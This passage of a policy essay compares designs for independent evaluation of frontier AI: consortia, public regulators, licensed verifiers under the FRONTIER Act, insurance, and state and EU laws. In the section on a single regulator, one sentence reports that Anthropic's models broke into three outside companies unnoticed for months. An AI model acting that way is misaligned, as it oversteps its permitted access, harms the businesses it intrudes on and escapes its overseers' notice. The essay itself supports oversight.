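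Whoever runs the core test should keep its questions private and replace them regularly, because developers have the most reason to train for a test that everyone uses. MLCommons already keeps unused prompts in reserve for this purpose. The other evaluators should also have some money to look for dangers the core test misses, and their discoveries could go into its next version.

### The proposal for a consortium

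Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers and outside evaluators form an international consortium. The consortium would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, produce standards, and help coordinate the response when a test reveals a danger. They also hoped it would widen the range of evaluators and make knowledge easier to share.

A central consortium would simplify communication. If six evaluators, five developers and four governments each dealt separately with everyone outside their own group, they would need 74 relationships, compared with 15 if they all went through the consortium. The consortium could also assign each neglected risk to a specific evaluator, which would help with both coverage gaps and the volunteer's dilemma.

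The main weakness of the proposal is that the consortium's members would include the companies it helps to examine. Developers know their systems best, so excluding them from technical discussions would be wasteful. But if they could influence which risks took priority or who received accreditation, they could influence several evaluators at once. A mistake by the consortium would also affect more evaluations than a mistake by any one evaluator.

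Several organisations now do parts of the job. The AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum terms, and the international network of government institutes publishes guidance and runs joint exercises. Developers and evaluators also meet in MLCommons' working group on AI risk, whose participants include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Accenture and AVERI, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. NIST, the American standards agency, has announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data, though its first three tasks concern image analysis rather than safety.

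None of these bodies appears to have the authority to assign an evaluator to a neglected risk or to order a second evaluation when two results conflict. Developers still make most of those choices through separate agreements. A smaller consortium could start by publishing a list of which risks each evaluator has examined in each model, when, and with what access. The list would need little confidential information, and donors could use it to fund work that nobody else is doing.

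## One regulator, several regulators or a licensed market

An organisation would need legal authority to assign evaluators to neglected risks and order second opinions. Lawmakers can arrange this in at least four ways. One public regulator could test the models itself, or several could share the job. The government could instead license private evaluators and make each developer hire one. Or a regulator could choose several private evaluators, pay them and check their work.

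| Design | Who compels access? | Who sets the risk threshold? | Who settles disagreement? | Who answers for a missed danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator that tests | The regulator, by law | The legislature or the regulator | The regulator, subject to appeal in court | The regulator |
| Several public regulators | Each one, within its own field or territory | Each one, unless a law fixes a common threshold | Sometimes a lead agency or a court, often nobody | All of them, so each can blame the others |
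| Licensed evaluators that developers hire | The law, which obliges a developer to admit the evaluator it hires | The government sets the goal, and evaluators propose how to measure it | The licensing authority, if it learns of the disagreement | The developer, and the evaluator through its licence |
| A regulator that commissions several evaluators | The regulator, which lends them its powers | The regulator | The regulator, preferably by a rule it fixed beforehand | The regulator for its decision, and the evaluators for their work |

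### One regulator

A regulator with a legal right of access doesn't have to stay on good terms with developers. It can demand training records, question staff, and return the year after an unfavourable report, whereas METR can do these things only while a company agrees. It can also apply the same tests to every developer, which makes the results comparable.

A single regulator would also see problems across the whole industry. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before anyone noticed. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A regulator with access to every developer could have ordered the same review at all of them within days.

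A single regulator also makes responsibility clearer. If it approves a model that then causes a disaster, legislators know whom to question. Four evaluators with narrow assignments could each truthfully say that the danger was outside their remit.

Scarce expertise can favour a single agency, although it is usually an argument against relying on government. Suppose a country has 40 people who can do this work, and any team needs eight of them to maintain secure access and test software. One agency would have 32 people left for testing, while four agencies would have eight in total.

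The best-known objection to a single regulator is capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without bribery. Officials may hope for a job in the industry or rely on its engineers to explain the technology, or their agency may have a second mission that conflicts with safety. The American agency that regulated the safety of offshore drilling also collected the government's revenue from it. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government gave these tasks to separate agencies. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose mission is to promote American business, so it could face a similar conflict if it gained the power to block a release.

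A single regulator also has to hire experts in competition with developers that can pay far more. If its test misses a danger, every company passes and no other official result contradicts the verdict. The regulator could reduce this risk by running two teams with different methods and publishing both results, although the teams would share a director and a budget.

### Dividing power among public regulators

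*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, gives a formal reason for dividing regulators. In its model, a government regulates a firm that knows more about its own costs than the government does. Regulators may find evidence about the firm, which they can't forge but can hide in return for favours. To keep regulators honest, the government has to make reporting worth at least as much to them as the firm would pay for their silence.

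A single regulator that sees all the evidence is in a strong position to sell the firm a favourable outcome. If two regulators each see only part of the evidence, and neither knows what the other has found, each has less to sell, and the government can prevent collusion more cheaply.

An example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from releasing an AI system, and one report of danger is enough to block the release. The system has two parts, and an inspector has a 50% chance of finding evidence of danger in each.

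If one inspector examines both parts, she has a 75% chance of finding something. If she does, her silence is worth $100 million to the developer, so the government must offer her that much to report it. On average, the government will pay $75 million.

Now suppose a different inspector examines each part. If the first finds something, there is still a 50% chance that the second has also found something and will report it, so the first inspector's silence is worth only $50 million. The government can therefore offer each inspector $50 million for a report. Each has a 50% chance of earning it, so the government pays $50 million in total on average, a third less than with one inspector.

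No government would pay inspectors such sums, but the same reasoning applies to smaller temptations, such as a well-paid job after leaving the agency. The reasoning assumes that some regulators might be dishonest, since separating reliably honest ones adds cost and prevents nothing. It also assumes that the regulators don't conspire with each other, and that they don't know what the other has found. If the developer and both inspectors know that only the first inspector has found evidence, her silence is again worth the full $100 million to the developer, and a reward of $50 million won't stop her from taking a bribe.

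Laffont and Martimort's regulators also look at different things, so the result supports dividing oversight of a developer, perhaps by having one agency examine its training records and another its security. It doesn't show that two agencies would measure the same danger more accurately than one.

Separating regulators has a further drawback in AI. When regulators don't know what the others have found, it is harder for them to collude, but it is also harder for honest regulators to combine their evidence. Regulators could file their findings with an outside body before talking to each other. This would make it harder to take bribes for withholding findings, and regulators could still pool their evidence afterwards.

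#### Two supervisors for the same bank

Many American banks with a state licence have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a schedule the banks don't control. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the ratings the two supervisors gave the same bank.

Federal and state supervisors applied the same rules, but federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. State supervisors then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The federal supervisors seem to have been right to be strict, because banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The economists found no sign that state officials were lenient in the hope of getting jobs in banking. Their leniency seems to reflect the greater weight they gave to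 the local economy and, to some extent, their more limited resources.

The second regulator therefore added information, but to interpret a rating, a reader needed to know which regulator's turn it was. A similar rotation could reveal which AI evaluators are lenient, provided the developer has no say in the schedule.

Banks could sometimes choose their regulator, which removed this protection. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. Several public regulators can therefore create the same problem as several private ones if companies can move between them.

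### Private regulators under licence

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets". The government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to achieve the outcome at lower cost, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that didn't achieve it.

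Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, calls his version "private governance". Developers could voluntarily seek certification from a licensed private body in return for some protection from lawsuits. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned his idea into model legislation.

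The case for both proposals is that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that any test they write into law will soon be out of date. A private evaluator can change its methods in a week and pay specialists more than a government can. Competition could also produce a wider range of methods, but only if evaluators can profit from using different ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to write such a market into federal law. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These developers would each have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, including for models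 used only inside the company.

The bill would solve several problems that evaluators now have. The developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or pay up to $1 million a day in penalties. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep it from the government. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Commerce Department could review any redaction that officials thought too broad.

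Evaluation results would probably be harder to compare. The bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but gives no number. Each IVO would propose its own tests and metrics when applying for a licence. One IVO might highly value faster medical research and approve a model that another would reject, and both could be following the law.

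#### Would developers hire lenient certifiers?

The AI Frontiers essay objects that under these plans developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This objection should be taken seriously, because New York's exhaust tests and Gujarat's old pollution audits both used licensed private inspectors and both had widespread false passes.

Supporters reply that the government would set the goal and control the licences. Fathom (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and verifiers to a single public standard, lets competing verifiers improve their methods, and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield add that a market would build expertise outside the developers.

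The threat of losing a licence is a serious deterrent only if somebody checks the work, because its strength depends on how likely a bad assessment is to be discovered. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million, and a lenient assessment has a 1% chance of leading to a visible failure and the IVO losing its licence. The expected loss is only $1 million, which extra business from a grateful client could easily exceed. If inspectors re-examined a random fifth of assessments and recognised leniency half the time, the chance of losing the licence would rise to about 11% and the expected loss to about $11 million.

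Outcome targets have the same weakness. Hadfield's idea suits accidents that happen often enough to measure their rate, such as self-driving car crashes. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compare two evaluators by how many each failed to prevent.

The FRONTIER Act could also encourage IVOs to report too many weaknesses. If a model turns out to be unsafe, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored them. An IVO would therefore have a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and readers would not know which ones it took seriously.

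The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But this protection would leave a careless IVO with little to lose except its licence.

Fathom, the leading supporter of a competitive market in IVOs, has doubts about competition where the stakes are highest. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* treats the choice between one IVO and a competitive market as an open question. It concludes that verification of catastrophic risks should be compulsory, and that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally. This concession is important because the FRONTIER Act would create a market for those compulsory assessments.

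A related proposal, published in Lawfare, would have developers regulate themselves through a single body under federal supervision, as American stockbrokers do. The Frontier Model Forum could take on this role if a law gave it binding authority and required every developer to join. Having one body would keep the rules consistent and prevent developers from switching to a more lenient regulator. But the companies would write the first draft of their own rules, so the government would need enough experts to notice what they had left out.

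### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing hired certifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk eventually pays for the mistake itself, so it has a reason to hire demanding evaluators, charge careless developers more, and refuse to cover the worst. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer whose premiums were low because it assessed risk carelessly would lose money.

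Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped to spread fire prevention. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI systems, so they have a financial interest in the idea, but the example is fair.

Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from them, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Many insurers are writing AI exclusions into their policies instead of competing to cover it. Losses could also be highly correlated, because a single faulty model might harm thousands of insured businesses at once.

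Insurers also have little reason to worry about losses larger than they could pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. An insurer with $5 billion in capital can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. It could charge just over one-twentieth of the expected damage and still expect a profit. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. This might persuade insurers to enter the market, but it would also give them less reason to study the worst outcomes.

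An insurance premium could still be informative, because it combines many judgements into one comparable number that the insurer backs with money. But a premium also reflects profit margins and the cost of capital, and insurers normally keep premiums and the assessments behind them private. The public would not learn much unless a law required publication.

Freedman and Hadfield think insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk until they have trusted outside assessments, and CSIS also recommends licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs). Insurance therefore probably couldn't replace other forms of oversight without good evaluators. It might work best for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them.

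### What the laws require

By December 2026, several governments had adopted parts of these designs.

| Law or agreement | Status | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | How many are required? | Who checks them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026; main rules due in 2027 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | None | A state agency, through designation, registration and complaints |
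| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Typically the company | Typically the company | None; the state may approve up to five IVOs | The consumer protection department |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | An independent audit every year | Unclear |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; not law | The developer | In effect, the developer | One IVO for the largest developers, plus an annual compliance audit | The Commerce Department |
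| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over frontier models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission, for its own evaluations | No fixed number | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | The developer | Not fixed | No fixed number | The Commission's AI Office, through developers' reports |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | An external auditor | An overseer whom the president promised to name |

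None of them clearly requires two evaluators to answer the same question about the same model. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act would need both an IVO and a compliance auditor, but the IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework is good enough, and the auditor would check whether the developer follows it.

#### California

The AI Frontiers essay says SB 813 failed, but the legislature passed a rewritten version and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how much the bill changed. In an earlier version, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

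The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which IVOs qualify and when to suspend them.

The companion law covers a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must register starting in 2029. Auditors may not examine their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. They also may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct.

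The auditor has to give its report to the company, but neither law requires the company to publish it. A developer could therefore commission several voluntary audits and show customers only the most favorable report. Withholding the other reports would be harder in court, because an injured person's lawyers could demand them.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify the companies' risk assessments. Requiring either would move California from a voluntary market towards compulsory inspection.

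#### Other states and Congress

Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The pilot could show whether IVOs compete by being strict or lenient, but only if the state collects all their findings and checks some of them.

Illinois will require major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, leaves the use of outside assessors almost entirely to developers, according to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*.

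These differences make the states a kind of experiment with several regulators, and Congress could end that experiment. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, the FRONTIER Act would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but if the federal licensing office made a mistake, no state could require an audit that might expose it.

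In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its other main author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that states may still move faster than Congress. Trahan is a Democrat and Obernolte a Republican, so a new version could keep support from both parties.

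#### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers of any body in the table. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and get access to the model to evaluate it. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. It can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

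The Commission can use these powers to order an evaluation only when the information it has received isn't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. Developers are responsible for most routine testing under the Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code specifies when independent assessments are required.

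Under the Code, developers generally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators before releasing a model that could pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, developers should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. The Code comes closer than the American laws to requiring several evaluators, but developers still select them and nobody has to coordinate the evaluators' questions.

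#### The White House accord

The accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. No court can enforce the accord, so it gives an auditor no power to enter a company that refuses.

### When the regulator commissions the evaluators

Britain's financial regulator already uses private experts for some investigations. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person", such as an accounting or law firm. The regulator can approve a reviewer the firm chooses or appoint one itself, and the firm pays in either case. This gives the regulator access to specialists it couldn't keep on staff, and lets it choose the reviewer when it doesn't trust the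 firm to do so.

An AI regulator could use the same power to commission two evaluators for its most important questions. It would give both the same version of a model and let each choose its own method. Each would file a report before seeing the other's. The regulator would publish both reports, after removing any dangerous details, and explain how it reached its decision. It could add a common test for all developers to keep the results comparable.

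The cost would be small compared with what developers spend. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so two audits of each of six developers would cost at least $12 million. That is more than CAISSI's annual budget, so the regulator would need a compulsory levy on developers or a much larger grant from the legislature.

Under this design, evaluators that depend on one regulator for most of their work may tell it what it wants to hear. A government eager to beat China might favour evaluators with reassuring findings, and an agency that wanted a bigger budget might favour those with alarming ones. If donors could continue to fund groups such as METR, and those groups had a legal right to publish, readers would have at least one source that the regulator hadn't chosen.

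The regulator also needs specialists of its own to write good questions and understand the answers. Without them, it might forward two conflicting reports to a minister without assessing either.

### Inspecting the evaluators

Any design that relies on private evaluators needs somebody to inspect them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the auditors of American public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which comes mainly from compulsory fees on public companies.

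The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select certain audits, read the files and question the auditors, but don't redo the whole audit. They found too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in the 2023 inspections and 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so these rates don't represent audits in general, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were false. Still, the rates show that licensed professionals can do a lot of bad work even when they know they may be inspected.

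Inspection seems to improve audits. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised experiment in Gujarat, but it supports the same conclusion.

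An auditor can undermine inspections if it learns in advance which audits will be examined. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and some of its staff obtained confidential lists of planned inspections. They reviewed and improved the files before the inspectors arrived, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. To guard against this, an AI inspectorate would have to keep secret which evaluations it planned to inspect and limit how soon its staff could join an evaluator.

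It would also lack the detailed auditing standards that PCAOB inspectors use. At first it might only be able to confirm that an evaluator ran the tests it described, tried seriously to bring out the model's abilities, and reported the awkward results.

The FRONTIER Act contains the beginning of such a system. The Commerce Department could at any time order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry it out, and it sets no minimum number of checks. The department could fix both gaps in its regulations by assigning a second IVO to a random sample of assessments each year. It would first have to license at least two IVOs that are competent to judge the same risk.
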